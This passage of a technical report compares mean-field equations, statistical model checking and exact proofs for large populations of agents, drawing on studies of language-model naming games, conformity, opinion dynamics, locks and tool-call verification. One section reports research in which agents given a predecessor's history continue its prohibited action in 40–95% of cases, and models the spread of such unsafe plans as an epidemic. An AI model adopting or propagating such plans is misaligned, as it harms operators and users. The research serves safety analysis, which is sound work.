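Excluding a probability above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million runs in which the event never occurs. This is feasible for the sound/faulty model. With 30,000 agents at equilibrium, a run of five time units has 150,000 events. A program that handles ten million events per second, a plausible speed for such a simple model, would finish all the runs in about 12 hours.

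Simulation soon becomes impractical for smaller probabilities. With 10,000 agents at equilibrium, the probability that more than 55% are faulty at a given moment is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Showing by simulation that the probability is no larger than this would take 10¹³ runs, or roughly 1,600 years at the same speed. Estimating a rare probability takes more runs than showing that it is no larger than a given value. For example, estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% of its value takes nearly 400 million runs.

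Importance sampling can help estimate the probability of a rare event. The program simulates an altered model in which the event is common, then corrects for the change by weighting each run by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, raising the spread rate from 2 to 2.4 makes the population settle near 58% faulty, so most runs pass 55%. Choosing the alteration is difficult. If the real system can reach the event by a route that the altered model seldom takes, the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign of the error in the results.

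### Properties without a deadline

A simulated run may never show whether a property such as "the faults eventually disappear" holds. Ballarini and colleagues stop each run at a time limit and count undecided runs as false, so their estimate tends to be too low. With 20 agents, half of them initially faulty, the true probability is 1, but a limit of ten time units would give an estimate of about 0.1. If the property were "a dangerous state eventually occurs", the same convention would make the system look safer than it is. Raising the limit is impractical with 100 agents, because a run takes 1.3 × 10⁸ time units on average to lose its last fault.

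Finite samples alone cannot settle such questions. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it shows heads. If heads is possible, the probability of eventually seeing it is 1, and otherwise it is 0. However many tails come up in a row, an observer cannot distinguish a coin without heads from one whose chance of heads is tiny. An analyst who knows a lower limit for every nonzero probability in the model can get a guarantee in principle, but the amount of simulation required is enormous. Budde and colleagues considered the average reward collected before reaching a goal in a model with five states and no nonzero probability below 0.05. Their proof required a bound on the run length of more than 500 million steps.

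### Choices that are open

A population Markov chain assigns a probability to every agent action. Some actions have no such probability because they depend on an adversary, a scheduler or a policy that may change. A Markov decision process represents these by allowing several actions in a state without assigning them probabilities. The operator then wants the worst case over all ways of choosing among the actions.

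When a model leaves choices open, simulation needs a rule for making them, and its result covers only that rule. In the sound/faulty model, each faulty agent contacts others at random, and a population that starts with 1% faulty has about 37.6% faulty at time 5. If faulty agents could choose their contacts and always chose sound ones, the drift would be x instead of x(1 − 2x), and every agent would be faulty by time 4.6. No number of runs with random contacts would show this. When Budde and colleagues used decision processes as test cases, they had the simulator choose uniformly at random. This is reasonable for testing a statistical method but gives no bound on the worst case.

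Kueffner and colleagues handle the best or worst case. Their program estimates the outcome of every action in every state and computes the optimal choices from the estimates. It therefore has to store the states, and 1,000 agents with four local states can be in about 168 million, even counting only how many agents are in each local state.

### A simulation with a language-model agent

Blando and colleagues tested how much computation is needed when one agent uses a language model. They started from Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents of two groups live on a grid and an agent moves to a random empty cell unless enough of its neighbours belong to its own group. The grid had 400 cells and, on average, about 320 agents. All but one counted their similar neighbours in the usual way. The remaining agent passed a short sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire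 is beautiful", to a language model instructed to like only blue or only red. For each neighbour, the language model then called one of two functions to count it as similar or different.

Before the main experiment, they tried four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on simple versions of this task. The smallest made wrong calls and sometimes never finished its answer. The next size got stuck when it had to classify three neighbours at once. The two largest passed every check, and the main experiment used the smaller of the two.

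MultiVeStA then estimated the average share of happy agents at each of 60 steps, with 95% intervals at most 0.1 wide. Both versions needed only 20 runs, which took about 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours, with it. Each run called the language model 61 times, at about 7.3 seconds per call.

The two versions showed no statistically significant difference, but the experiment was very unlikely to detect one. A single agent's happiness changes the share by about 0.3 percentage points, while the intervals allow an error of 5 points. The agent's task also had a known right answer, and the model had already passed it.

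If all 320 agents had used the language model at the same speed, one answer after another, the 20 runs would have taken 33 days. The 9,701 runs that a Clopper–Pearson interval may need for an error of 0.01 would have taken about 44 years. Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computing. Reusing simulated runs might reduce it. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) splits long scenarios into parts, simulates each part separately, and uses importance sampling to answer questions about combinations that have not been simulated.

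The analyst also needs a rule for runs in which the model gets stuck. Discarding them means estimating the probability only for runs that produce an answer, so it is safer to count them as failures.

### The cost compared with the fluid equation

For the sound/faulty model up to time 5, a program can solve the fluid equation in about 500 small steps, which take well under a millisecond. Simulating 18,445 runs at equilibrium, at ten million events per second, takes about five minutes for 30,000 agents and two and a half hours for a million. The difference matters most when trying many settings. Testing 10,000 combinations of rates would take a few seconds with the equation and about a month with simulations of 30,000 agents.

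Simulation works better for small populations, where runs take little compute and the mean-field error is large. Its estimates also come with a stated confidence, which the fluid equation lacks unless someone has proved an error bound. Unlike the fluid limit, simulation can estimate the probability that the faulty fraction exceeds 55%.

When the agents are language models, solving the fluid equation requires no answers from the model, but the analyst must first estimate the rates. Estimating one transition probability to within 0.01 can take 9,701 answers, or about 20 hours at 7.3 seconds each, and the analyst needs estimates for every local state at several values of the occupancy measure. The total is still far less than 44 years, but the saving depends on a fast surrogate, fitted to these answers, behaving like the language model once the agents interact.

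## Do populations of language-model agents follow mean-field predictions?

Since 2025, several researchers have built surrogates of this kind and compared large simulated populations with mean-field equations. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough comparison. Its agents play a game so simple that a table can record all of a language model's behaviour in it.

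### The naming game

In the naming game, a population has to settle on a shared word without central coordination. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, such as "short" and "tall", without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, each agent gains 100 points, and otherwise each loses 50. An agent's prompt contains the rules and its last five interactions, and the model has to say which word the player should pick next. The prompt does not mention a population or tell the agents to agree as a group.

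Flint and colleagues used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B) and eleven word pairs for which earlier research had found language models to be biased. All agents in a population used the same model.

An agent's local state is its memory of up to five interactions. Each remembered interaction is one of four combinations, because the agent and its partner each said one of two words. This gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, Flint and colleagues gave the model the matching prompt and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. The resulting table replaces the language model. A simulated agent looks up its memory, picks a word at random with the stored probability and adds the interaction to its memory.

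With the table in place, the game is a population Markov chain that meets the conditions of Kurtz's theorem. The agents are interchangeable, the number of local states is fixed, and each interaction changes the memories of only two agents. Exact checking is infeasible even for 24 agents, which can be distributed among the 1,365 local states in more than 10⁵¹ ways.

Whether the results also hold for live language models depends on how well the table represents them. Flint and colleagues checked this in two ways:

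- For Phi-4 and one word pair, with memories shortened to three interactions, they generated 1,000 answers for each of the 64 full memories. In 4 of the 64 cases the answers differed from the stored probability at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about three.
- They ran populations of live models for three combinations of model and word pair, and the outcomes were close to those of the simulated agents. They made 50 live runs per population size, or 20 for Llama. The standard error was therefore up to 7 or 11 percentage points, and the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

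### Outcomes that depend on population size

In simulated populations of 24 agents, interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where the model had none. Llama prefers "straight" to "gay" on its first move, but populations of six or more Llama agents tend to settle on "gay". The four models have almost the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi-4 populations settle on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settle on "his".

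As the population grows, one of the two words, which Flint and colleagues call the strong word, wins more often. For GPT-4o and one word pair, it won 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of runs at four increasing population sizes. Above some critical size, every run that reached agreement ended with the strong word. The critical size was only 2 for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Rare exceptions are still possible above the critical size, because Flint and colleagues generally made 1,000 runs per size, and 1,000 runs without an exception rule out only probabilities above about 0.3%.

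Kurtz's theorem explains the pattern. Every agent starts with an empty memory, so all populations start from the same point, from which the differential equation has a single solution. In a small population, a word that succeeds by chance in the first few encounters enters most memories and takes over within a few rounds. In a large one, these chance results average out. Random deviations from the equation's solution are of order 1/√N, so a critical size of 10,000 suggests that the solution passes within a few percentage points of the boundary between the two outcomes.

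### The mean-field equation

Let x_k be the fraction of agents whose memory is in state k, and measure time so that each agent interacts once per time unit on average. The equation is

$$\frac{d}{dt}x_k(t)=\sum_{i,j}P_k(i,j)\,x_i(t)\,x_j(t)\;-\;x_k(t).$$

The subtracted term removes the agents that leave state k when they interact. In the sum, x_i x_j is the probability that an agent in state i meets one in state j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent is in state k after they interact. For example, if the first agent picks "short" with probability 0.9 and its partner does so with probability 0.6, then with probability 0.54 the first agent adds "I said short, my partner said short" to its memory and drops its oldest interaction.

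Full agreement means that every agent's memory contains the same word ten times. This is an equilibrium only if a model with that memory picks the word again with probability 1. Softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, never gives exactly 1, so agreement is strictly speaking metastable, but it can last far longer than any simulation.

Flint and colleagues calculated the stability of both agreement states for all 44 combinations of model and word pair. In 32 of them both states are stable, so the equation has several attractors and the outcome depends on the starting point. The strong word wins in these cases because the solution that starts with empty memories leads to it. A large population that had already agreed on the other word would keep it.

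The equation also accounts for populations that never agree. Among Llama agents, the share of runs that reached agreement fell as the population grew for two word pairs, "less"/"more" and "old"/"young". Both agreement states are unstable for the first pair, while one is unstable and the other borderline for the second. For both pairs, the equation's solutions end in a mixture of the two words, as the large simulated populations do. A few runs of small Qwen populations with "husband"/"wife" also failed to agree within the 1,000-round limit.

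Flint and colleagues compared the same populations with an older theory, the minimal naming game. It fitted Phi-4 best, but even Phi-4 populations diverged strongly from its predictions for five of the eleven word pairs. The theory gives every agent a fixed bias, whereas a language model's preference changes with its memory.

### Committed minorities

A follow-up, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, starts from populations that already agree and adds a fraction p of committed agents, which always say the other word. In the language of this report, the committed agents are a second class with a single local state. The equilibrium equation gains one term:

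$$x_k=\sum_{i,j}x_i x_j P_k(i,j)+p\sum_i x_i Q_k(i).$$

The sums run over the ordinary agents, whose fractions add up to 1 − p. Q_k(i) is the probability that an ordinary agent in state i moves to state k after meeting a committed one.

The critical mass is the smallest p at which the ordinary agents give up their word. In small populations it varies from run to run and changes with N. Above a certain size it settles at a fixed value, which the mean-field equation reproduces. As p grows, the set of starting points from which the population keeps its word shrinks.

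The critical mass depends on the direction of the change. Among agents that use a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a committed minority of 3% was enough to move the population from one word to another, while the reverse took more than 63%. For another pair of words, the thresholds were 21% and 29%. Populations abandoned some words without any committed agents and kept others however large the committed group was. Experiments with human participants in similar games have found a threshold of about 25%. No single threshold applies to all language models, so a modeller has to solve the equation for each model and pair of words.

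### Conformity and the length of the list

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied agents without memory. At each step, one agent receives a list of all the other agents' opinions and has to support one of two opinions. The study covers nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

Let m be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion follows one formula:

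$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left(1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right).$$

The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their bias towards the first opinion. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, where it belongs to the Curie–Weiss model. If every agent updates once per time unit on average, the mean-field equation is

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\tanh[\beta(m+h)]-m.$$

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent that sees an even split picks the favoured opinion 60% of the time. The equation has two stable equilibria, with 98.7% and 3.5% of agents holding the favoured opinion, and the boundary between them is at about 40%. A large population that starts below the boundary therefore ends up almost unanimous for the opinion its agents are biased against. In a population of 50 this state is only metastable, but by exact calculation it lasts about 56,000 rounds on average.

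Two stable equilibria exist only if β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough (|h| < 0.27 for β = 2). By this test, about 60% of the opinion pairs had two equilibria for Gemma 3 27B and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check this prediction, which assumes an infinite population, De Marzo and colleagues started populations of 50 language-model agents with 95% of them holding the opinion the model is biased against, for 20 pairs per model and 10 runs per pair. The populations mostly stayed in that state when the formula predicted two equilibria and returned to the favoured opinion otherwise.

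De Marzo and colleagues also measured the response curve with lists of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents, for three models and three opinion pairs. The curve kept its shape, but as the list grew, β held steady or rose slightly and the bias weakened. These changes matter because Kurtz's theorem requires the rates to approach functions that do not depend on N. An analyst should therefore fit the curve at the population size of interest instead of extrapolating from 50 agents.

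For some models, the list itself becomes a problem in large groups. De Marzo, Castellano and García found that agreement breaks down above a critical group size, about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement on six models. Agreement breaks down where β falls below 1, because a neutral population then drifts back to an even split. The estimated critical size was about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,600 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. Itkin found no critical size for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or a DeepSeek model. The estimates are rough because the method overstates β for small groups.

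Every model recognised a clear majority at any list length, but the weaker ones failed to recognise narrow majorities in long lists. When Itkin added the two totals to GPT-4o's prompt, β stopped falling. The critical size therefore came from the difficulty of counting, and a designer can remove it by giving each agent a tally.

### When the error stops falling

Itkin mainly asks a general question about surrogates: if an analyst replaces a whole population with one average agent that responds to the average signal, does the error shrink as the population grows?

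The main test uses EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household is a language model that decides every month whether to work and how much to consume. Itkin fitted a formula with twelve parameters to several thousand decisions by a DeepSeek model, which cost less than a dollar, and then simulated populations of these fitted households. They received an economic signal in one of three ways:

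- **Global:** every agent sees the same number. The error falls like 1/√N.
- **Community:** each of a fixed number of communities sees its own distorted version. The error does not fall as N grows. It falls only if there are more communities, like one over the square root of their number.
- **Private:** each agent sees its own distorted version. The error falls at first, then levels off at a floor that depends on the shape of the agent's response.

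The error floor under private signals arises because the agents' response is nonlinear, so their average response to different signals can differ from their response to the average signal. Suppose each agent works with probability equal to the signal it sees, capped at 1, and the true signal is 1. If half of the agents see 1.2 and half see 0.8, the first half always work and the rest work 80% of the time, so 90% work on average. The mean-field prediction uses a single average agent, which sees 1 and always works. The prediction is therefore off by ten percentage points, however many agents there are.

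The error levels off where the random fluctuations, which shrink like 1/√N, become smaller than this fixed bias. Itkin calls the population size where this happens the knee:

$$N^*=\frac{v_1}{m_1^2}.$$

Here m_1 is the bias and v_1 the variance of one agent's response to the distorted signals. The decision to work has a strongly curved response, with a bias of 0.018 and a knee at about 29 agents. Its error was flat from 100 to 3,200 agents, as the formula predicts. The consumption response is nearly linear, so its knee is at about 25,000 agents and its error was still falling at 3,200. The estimate of 29 is rough, since reading the knee directly from simulated errors gave about 140.

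Neither error floor shows that large populations behave unpredictably. Under private signals, the population does converge as N grows, but to the average of the agents' responses, which differs from the single average agent's response to the average signal. Under community signals, a model with a separate equation for each community removed most of the error, for the same reason that agents with different recovery rates needed separate classes.

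Itkin repeated the comparison on thirteen sets of decisions from models made by five companies. In twelve of them, the error fell under a global signal, levelled off under community signals, and fell again when each community had its own equation. In the exception, GPT-4o mini, the separate equations reduced the error less than the test required.

In another experiment, a DeepSeek model's change of attitude depended on its earlier interactions as well as the current one. Together, the earlier interactions had 47% as much weight as the current one, and nearly all of that weight came from the last few. A mean-field model of such agents therefore has to include recent history in the local state, as the table of 1,365 memories does.

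### A population without a smooth response

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested a mean-field law on 20 agents that all used Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model than those in the naming game. Each agent repeatedly chose one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. One reward rose towards position 12, where it was worth 12g, and a bonus γ was available only at position 0, which the designer wanted agents to choose. Agents also earned a little extra for standing with others.

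The law predicts that the population's average distance from position 0 is proportional to Vg/γ, where V is the variance of the agents' positions. Doubling the reward should then double the distance. Qian ran each of nine combinations of g and γ eight times, for 72 runs in total. Qian decided before the runs that the test would count only if V was at least 5.31, a quarter of its value for randomly scattered agents.

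No run met the condition. The agents gathered in one place, so the largest variance was 4.85 and the median was zero. All 20 agents stood on position 0 in every run when the bonus was larger than 12g, and nearly all stood at or near position 12 when it was much smaller. In between, the outcome could differ from run to run. With γ = 6 and 12g = 8.4, seven runs ended near the reward and one ended near position 0.

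Qian concludes that the law's domain "has not been found" but explicitly does not call the law false. This result makes sense because the law assumes a gradual response, whereas agents that reliably pick the better-paid option all switch when the two payoffs cross. Mean-field theory can describe such abrupt switches, as well as populations with two stable outcomes, but it needs different equations for them.

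Qian used 20 agents in all 72 runs, so the experiment cannot show whether larger populations approach a limit. Under mean-field theory, we would expect 20 agents near a boundary between two attractors to reach different outcomes under identical conditions. In the naming game, such differences disappeared as the population grew. The bistable settings would be worth repeating with 200 agents.

### The failure of consensus theory

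In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) tests classical consensus models, in which each agent moves to a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours' opinions. In these models, the network determines how fast the population agrees and, in the standard symmetric case, the final opinion equals the initial average.

An opinion here is an agent's credence, the probability it assigns to a statement such as "goldfish have a three-second memory". Dhayalkar told a model that it had previously stated one credence and that a peer had stated another, then read the model's new credence from the probabilities of its possible answers. Dhayalkar made 73,080 such measurements across eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

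All of the models broke the averaging rule. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new credences were outside the range between the two earlier ones. When the two agents disagreed by at least 0.3, 5% to 24% of the updates moved away from the peer's credence, which no weighted average with non-negative weights can do.

Dhayalkar then fitted an update function to each model's measurements and compared it with averaging on live populations of 12 agents. Averaging's error in predicting the next round was 1.3 to 4 times as large as the fitted function's. In simulations of 10,000 agents with the fitted functions, populations of four models, including a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, ended up believing false claims as a small upward drift in each conversation accumulated over 30 rounds.

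These simulations resemble mean-field models, since each agent meets a random neighbour and changes its state by a rule that does not depend on N. The results therefore count against one update rule, and they give some support to measuring the rule first and working out the population's behaviour from it. The support is limited because Dhayalkar checked the accuracy of the fitted functions one round ahead, and small errors can build up over 30 rounds, as the drift does.

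In the same simulations, network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average credence. If this held generally, mean-field models would be much easier to justify, since they usually ignore the network. However, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, report that network structure matters a great deal. They built five networks with different degrees of homophily, the tendency of links to join agents with the same opinion. Populations with little homophily converged, while strong homophily could keep groups with different opinions apart.

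The two findings are compatible. Dhayalkar generated networks without regard to opinions, so an agent's neighbours were roughly a random sample of the population. Cau and colleagues arranged the links by opinion, so many agents saw a biased sample. Dionigi and Keliger's error bound is likewise smaller when the initial state is homogeneous. Cau and colleagues also found that two models behaved differently on comparable networks.

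### Failed laws and the limit theorem

Kurtz's theorem takes the agents' rates as given and describes what a large population with those rates will do. Proportional response, averaging and fixed bias are guesses about the rates. The experiments show that these guesses are poor for the models tested, which is a reason to measure the rates. The results would be evidence against using the limit itself only if the gap between the population and the equation failed to shrink as N grew even with the correct rates, and none of these studies reports that.

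An experiment cannot refute a theorem, but it can show that a real system does not meet the theorem's conditions. For language-model agents some conditions are clearly at risk:

- The number of local states must stay fixed. It is 1,365 in the naming game, but an agent with a long context has far too many possible histories to list, so a modeller has to decide which differences matter.
- The rates must settle down as N grows. This can fail when each agent reads a list of everyone else's opinions.
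- The rates must not jump. The responses of Claude Opus 4.8 in Qian's experiment looked like a step.
- There must be no common noise. Signals shared within a few large communities are one source of it.

The rates can also be wrong, and a larger population does not correct them. Suppose the true spread rate in the sound/faulty model is 2 but an analyst estimates it as 2.1. The predicted equilibrium is then 52.4% faulty instead of 50%. For 30,000 agents, random variation around the equilibrium is only 0.4 percentage points, so a 5% error in one rate shifts the prediction by about six times as much. If all agents use the same language model, they also share any mistake in its table, so their individual errors do not cancel out.

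### How large the tested populations were

Most of the large populations in these studies consist of fitted agents:

| Study | Live language-model agents | Fitted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flint and colleagues (2025) | three comparisons, 20 or 50 runs per size | up to about 10,000 |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 50 per population | none |
| Itkin | none | up to 3,200 in the test of signals |
| Qian | 20 per population | none |
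| Dhayalkar | 12 per population | 10,000 |

Itkin, Qian and Dhayalkar each worked alone, and other researchers have had little time to check their recent preprints. Itkin committed each set of predictions to the project's repository together with its results, so readers cannot tell from the record which came first. Each population in the table consists of copies of one model. The agents only pick a word, an opinion or a position, state a probability, or make a household's monthly decision. Nobody has yet compared a mean-field equation with a large population of agents that write code, use tools or work for hours.

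The evidence is also limited by the models tested. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4 came out in 2024, and Dhayalkar's models are small. Itkin's measurements suggest that newer models read long lists more accurately, which would bring them closer to the theory's assumptions. Qian's results suggest that capable models respond more abruptly, which would make smooth equations less suitable. There is too little evidence on newer models to say which effect matters more.

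A direct test on live agents would not be very expensive. In the naming game, 100 runs of 20 rounds with 1,000 agents take four million model calls. These would cost about 13,000 dollars at the price of Qian's 43,074 calls to Claude Opus 4.8, which was about a third of a cent each. Runs with 100 and 300 agents would add about 5,000 dollars, and comparing the three sizes would show whether the gap between live populations and the equation shrinks like 1/√N.

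## Distribution-level guarantees compared with exact proofs for deployed AI agents

A fluid model with well-measured rates can support some claims about a population of AI agents but not others. Claims differ in which population sizes they cover, which runs they cover, and with what certainty. The sound/faulty model gives an example of each kind:

| Kind of statement | Population sizes | Runs | Example |
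|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parameterized proof | every N | every run | A population without faults never acquires one |
| Fluid limit of the whole population | N tending to infinity | all but a share that tends to zero, up to a fixed time | The faulty fraction stays within two percentage points of the solved curve up to time 5 |
| Fluid model checking of one agent | all N above an unknown size | a probability | A sound agent becomes faulty within two time units with probability about 0.11 |
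| Statistical model checking | the simulated N | a probability, with a stated confidence | Among 1,000 agents, at most 55% are faulty at time 5 with probability at least 0.9 |

All four statements are about a model, so each protects an operator only if the parts of the model it depends on are correct. The exact proof depends only on the rule that a new fault needs an existing one, so it holds whether the spread rate is 2 or 200. The other three statements change with the rates.

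### Two agents holding one lock

Mutual exclusion requires that at most one agent uses a shared resource at a time. Suppose N = 30,000 agents share one lock on a deployment script. If two agents hold it at once, they make up 2/N of the population, or about 0.007%. This fraction goes to zero as N grows, so the fluid limit has no lock holders whether or not the lock works.

Violations need not become rarer as the population grows. Suppose an agent checks whether a lock is free and then takes 0.6 seconds to record its claim. If the whole population checks the lock once a minute on average, the probability that another agent checks in that time and also finds the lock free is 1 − e^(−0.01), about 1%. If a holder keeps the lock for a minute on average, agents take it about 700 times a day, and on about seven of those occasions a second agent claims it too. These numbers are the same for 100 agents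 and for a million, as long as the total rate of checks is the same.

Now suppose that checking and claiming happen in a single indivisible step. Let a bit be 1 when the lock is taken and 0 when it is free. The number of holders always equals this bit:

- At the start, both are 0.
- An agent can take the lock only when the bit is 0, so there are no other holders. This step makes both numbers 1.
- When the holder releases the lock, both return to 0.
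- No other step changes either number.

The argument does not depend on the number of agents or their speed, so it holds for every N and every run. The broken lock and the correct one have the same fluid limit, so no calculation on that limit can tell them apart. A correction of order 1/N does not help either, because it gives only the average number of holders, and an average of 0.5 could mean one holder half of the time or two holders a quarter of the time.

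Bortolussi (2012), in *Hybrid Behaviour of Markov Population Models*, states that in general a fluid approximation applies only if every component is present in large numbers and event rates depend continuously on those numbers. The lock example is an inference from this restriction. Bortolussi's remedy is a hybrid model, of the same kind as the limit for a population with a slowly switching supervisor. For the lock, the number of holders would stay a whole number while the shares of idle and waiting agents followed a differential equation. This model would show the seven collisions a day, but it would not prove that collisions are impossible, because any violation whose rate falls to zero as N grows disappears from this limit too.

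If the number of locks grows with N, a fluid model can track the share of locks that have two holders. But that share can tend to zero even if a few locks have two holders at every population size, so the operator would still need an exact proof to rule out violations.

Locks are harder to design for AI agents than for ordinary programs because an agent may spend seconds or minutes generating text between reading shared data and changing it. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and starts to write a flight booking. Meanwhile the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the wrong flight. Khan used the model checker TLC to find examples of four such anomalies, each with two agents and at most four operations. These small examples show that the anomalies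 can happen, but they can't show that a fix works with more agents or operations. For the fixes, Khan wrote proofs that Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, checks automatically.

One fix makes other agents wait while an agent generates text. It raised token use to at most 1.6 times the baseline with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other lets agents work at the same time and rejects a change if the data it was based on has since changed, which added about 8% on one workload. Khan's framework assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input. Sampled language models do not, and Khan treats this as a limitation of the results. The proofs also don't cover liveness, the guarantee that every waiting agent eventually gets its turn.

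### When a yes or no is not enough

A correct lock can still create a large backlog. Suppose each agent holds the lock for five seconds while it generates text, so the lock can serve 17,280 agents a day. If each of 30,000 agents needs it once a day, about 12,700 are still waiting at the end of the first day, even though no two agents held the lock at the same time. A fluid model predicts this backlog from the rates at which requests arrive and are served.

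More than 55% of the agents can be faulty at once whether there are 100 agents or 10,000, so an exact check gives the same answer for both populations. Near equilibrium, however, this is common with 100 agents and extremely rare with 10,000. An operator deciding how much spare capacity to buy needs the probabilities.

The spread of bad behaviour between AI agents raises the same kind of question. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, adapt epidemic models to it. An agent that adopts an unsafe plan passes it on at some rate λ until it recovers or someone isolates it, at rate γ. If each recipient adopts the plan with probability q, one such agent produces

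$$R_0=\frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\,q$$

others on average. Below 1, a single case leads to 1/(1 − R₀) cases in total on average, or 10 for R₀ = 0.9. Above 1, it can grow into a large outbreak. In the sound/faulty model R₀ is 2.

To measure how readily agents adopt a plan, Wu and colleagues gave agents the history of a task in which a predecessor was about to take a prohibited action, and told them to continue. Four model configurations each faced 20 scenarios. They took the harmful action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. If q were 0.4, R₀ would stay below 1 only if each affected agent passed its plan to fewer than 2.5 others. Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R₀ directly from their benchmark, because they constructed the histories artificially and did not measure how often agents pass plans on.

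*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a similar threshold for LLM trading agents: an outbreak is possible if the number of agents each message reaches, times the probability that a recipient passes it on, exceeds 1. On a forum where every agent reads every post, a message reaches N − 1 agents, so even the most resistant model in that study would cross the threshold in a population of more than ten. The influence of one agent then grows with N instead of staying bounded, which violates the conditions of Kurtz's theorem. A fluid model fitted to a forum of 100 agents therefore could not be used for one of 30,000.

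### One failure in 10,000

Suppose that each agent has a probability of 1 in 10,000 of causing a failure on a given day. With 30,000 agents, the expected number of failures is

$$30{,}000\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=3$$

per day, or about 1,100 a year. The fluid model would record a failing fraction of 0.01% and could be accurate to several decimal places.

The expected number of failures per day is 3 regardless of how the failures depend on one another, but the dependence affects how they are spread across days. If agents fail independently, a day has no failures with probability e^(−3), about 5%, and ten or more with probability about 0.1%. If instead a common cause makes all agents fail together on one day in 10,000, that day has 30,000 failures and the other 9,999 have none.

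The unit a failure probability is stated per also matters. Anthropic's monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions, and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per decision would mean about 100,000 failures in a billion decisions.

Three failures a day are acceptable if each does limited damage, gets noticed, can be reversed, and does not spread. If a failed report costs 20 dollars to redo, the expected loss is 60 dollars a day. If a failure exposes a customer database, even one is too many, and with independent failures the daily chance of at least one is 95%. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a per-agent probability of about 1 in 3 million. Showing this by observation, with 95% confidence, takes about nine million independent agent-days without a failure, or nearly 300 days for the whole population, and the operator would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

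If three agents fail on the same day and faults spread as in the sound/faulty model, each outbreak dies out with probability about one half. With probability about 7/8, at least one grows until about 15,000 agents are faulty. The estimate of three failures is therefore useful only with evidence that R₀ is below 1.

### Where language-model agents break the assumptions

Exact proofs and fluid models both have trouble with agents with long memories, because the number of possible states grows quickly with memory length. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks language models that choose moves in small environments, such as a 4 × 4 grid of ice with holes, where the agent often slips sideways. The tool queries the model for its move in each reachable position, builds the resulting Markov chain and computes the exact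 probability of reaching the goal or a hole. This works because the model sees only the current position and, with fixed random seeds, always gives the same answer. If the prompt also listed the last five positions, there could be up to 16 × 4⁵ = 16,384 different prompts instead of 16. With a long context, there would be too many to check.

A proof can avoid this problem by covering the agent's actions instead of the agent itself. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks every tool call before it happens. People write the policy in Lean 4, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. A call goes through only if a rule permits it, no rule forbids it, all applicable requirements hold, and all the data the rules need is present and well-formed. The rules can refer to the past, for example to require that an agent read an order before changing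 it. By contrast, Cedar, a common language for access rules, has difficulty with rules about the order of actions because it is stateless, according to *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026).

Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every possible history, any call the program allows satisfies the policy. The proof treats the agent as a source of arbitrary calls, so the result holds regardless of how long the agent's memory is, which model it uses, or whether an attacker controls it. It also holds for any number of agents, if the program examines all of their calls. The theorem requires that the program's information about the outside world is accurate and that every consequential call passes through the program.

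Shared weights can correlate agents' errors, which matters for both distribution-level guarantees and exact proofs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Copies of one model should share even more errors. A fluid model that treats agents' errors as independent then leaves out a form of common noise. Exact proofs can rely on a similar assumption. A majority vote of three checkers is provably right if at most one of them is wrong. If each errs 5% of the time, this condition fails 0.7% of the time when their errors are independent, but 5% of the time when all three always err together.

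Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the correlations between pairs of agents do not determine how often all the agents fail together. For example, suppose that three agents are each wrong half of the time and any two of them are independent. If the third is also independent of the other two together, all three are wrong in 1/8 of cases. If the third is instead wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, every pair is still independent, but all three are wrong in 1/4 of cases. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

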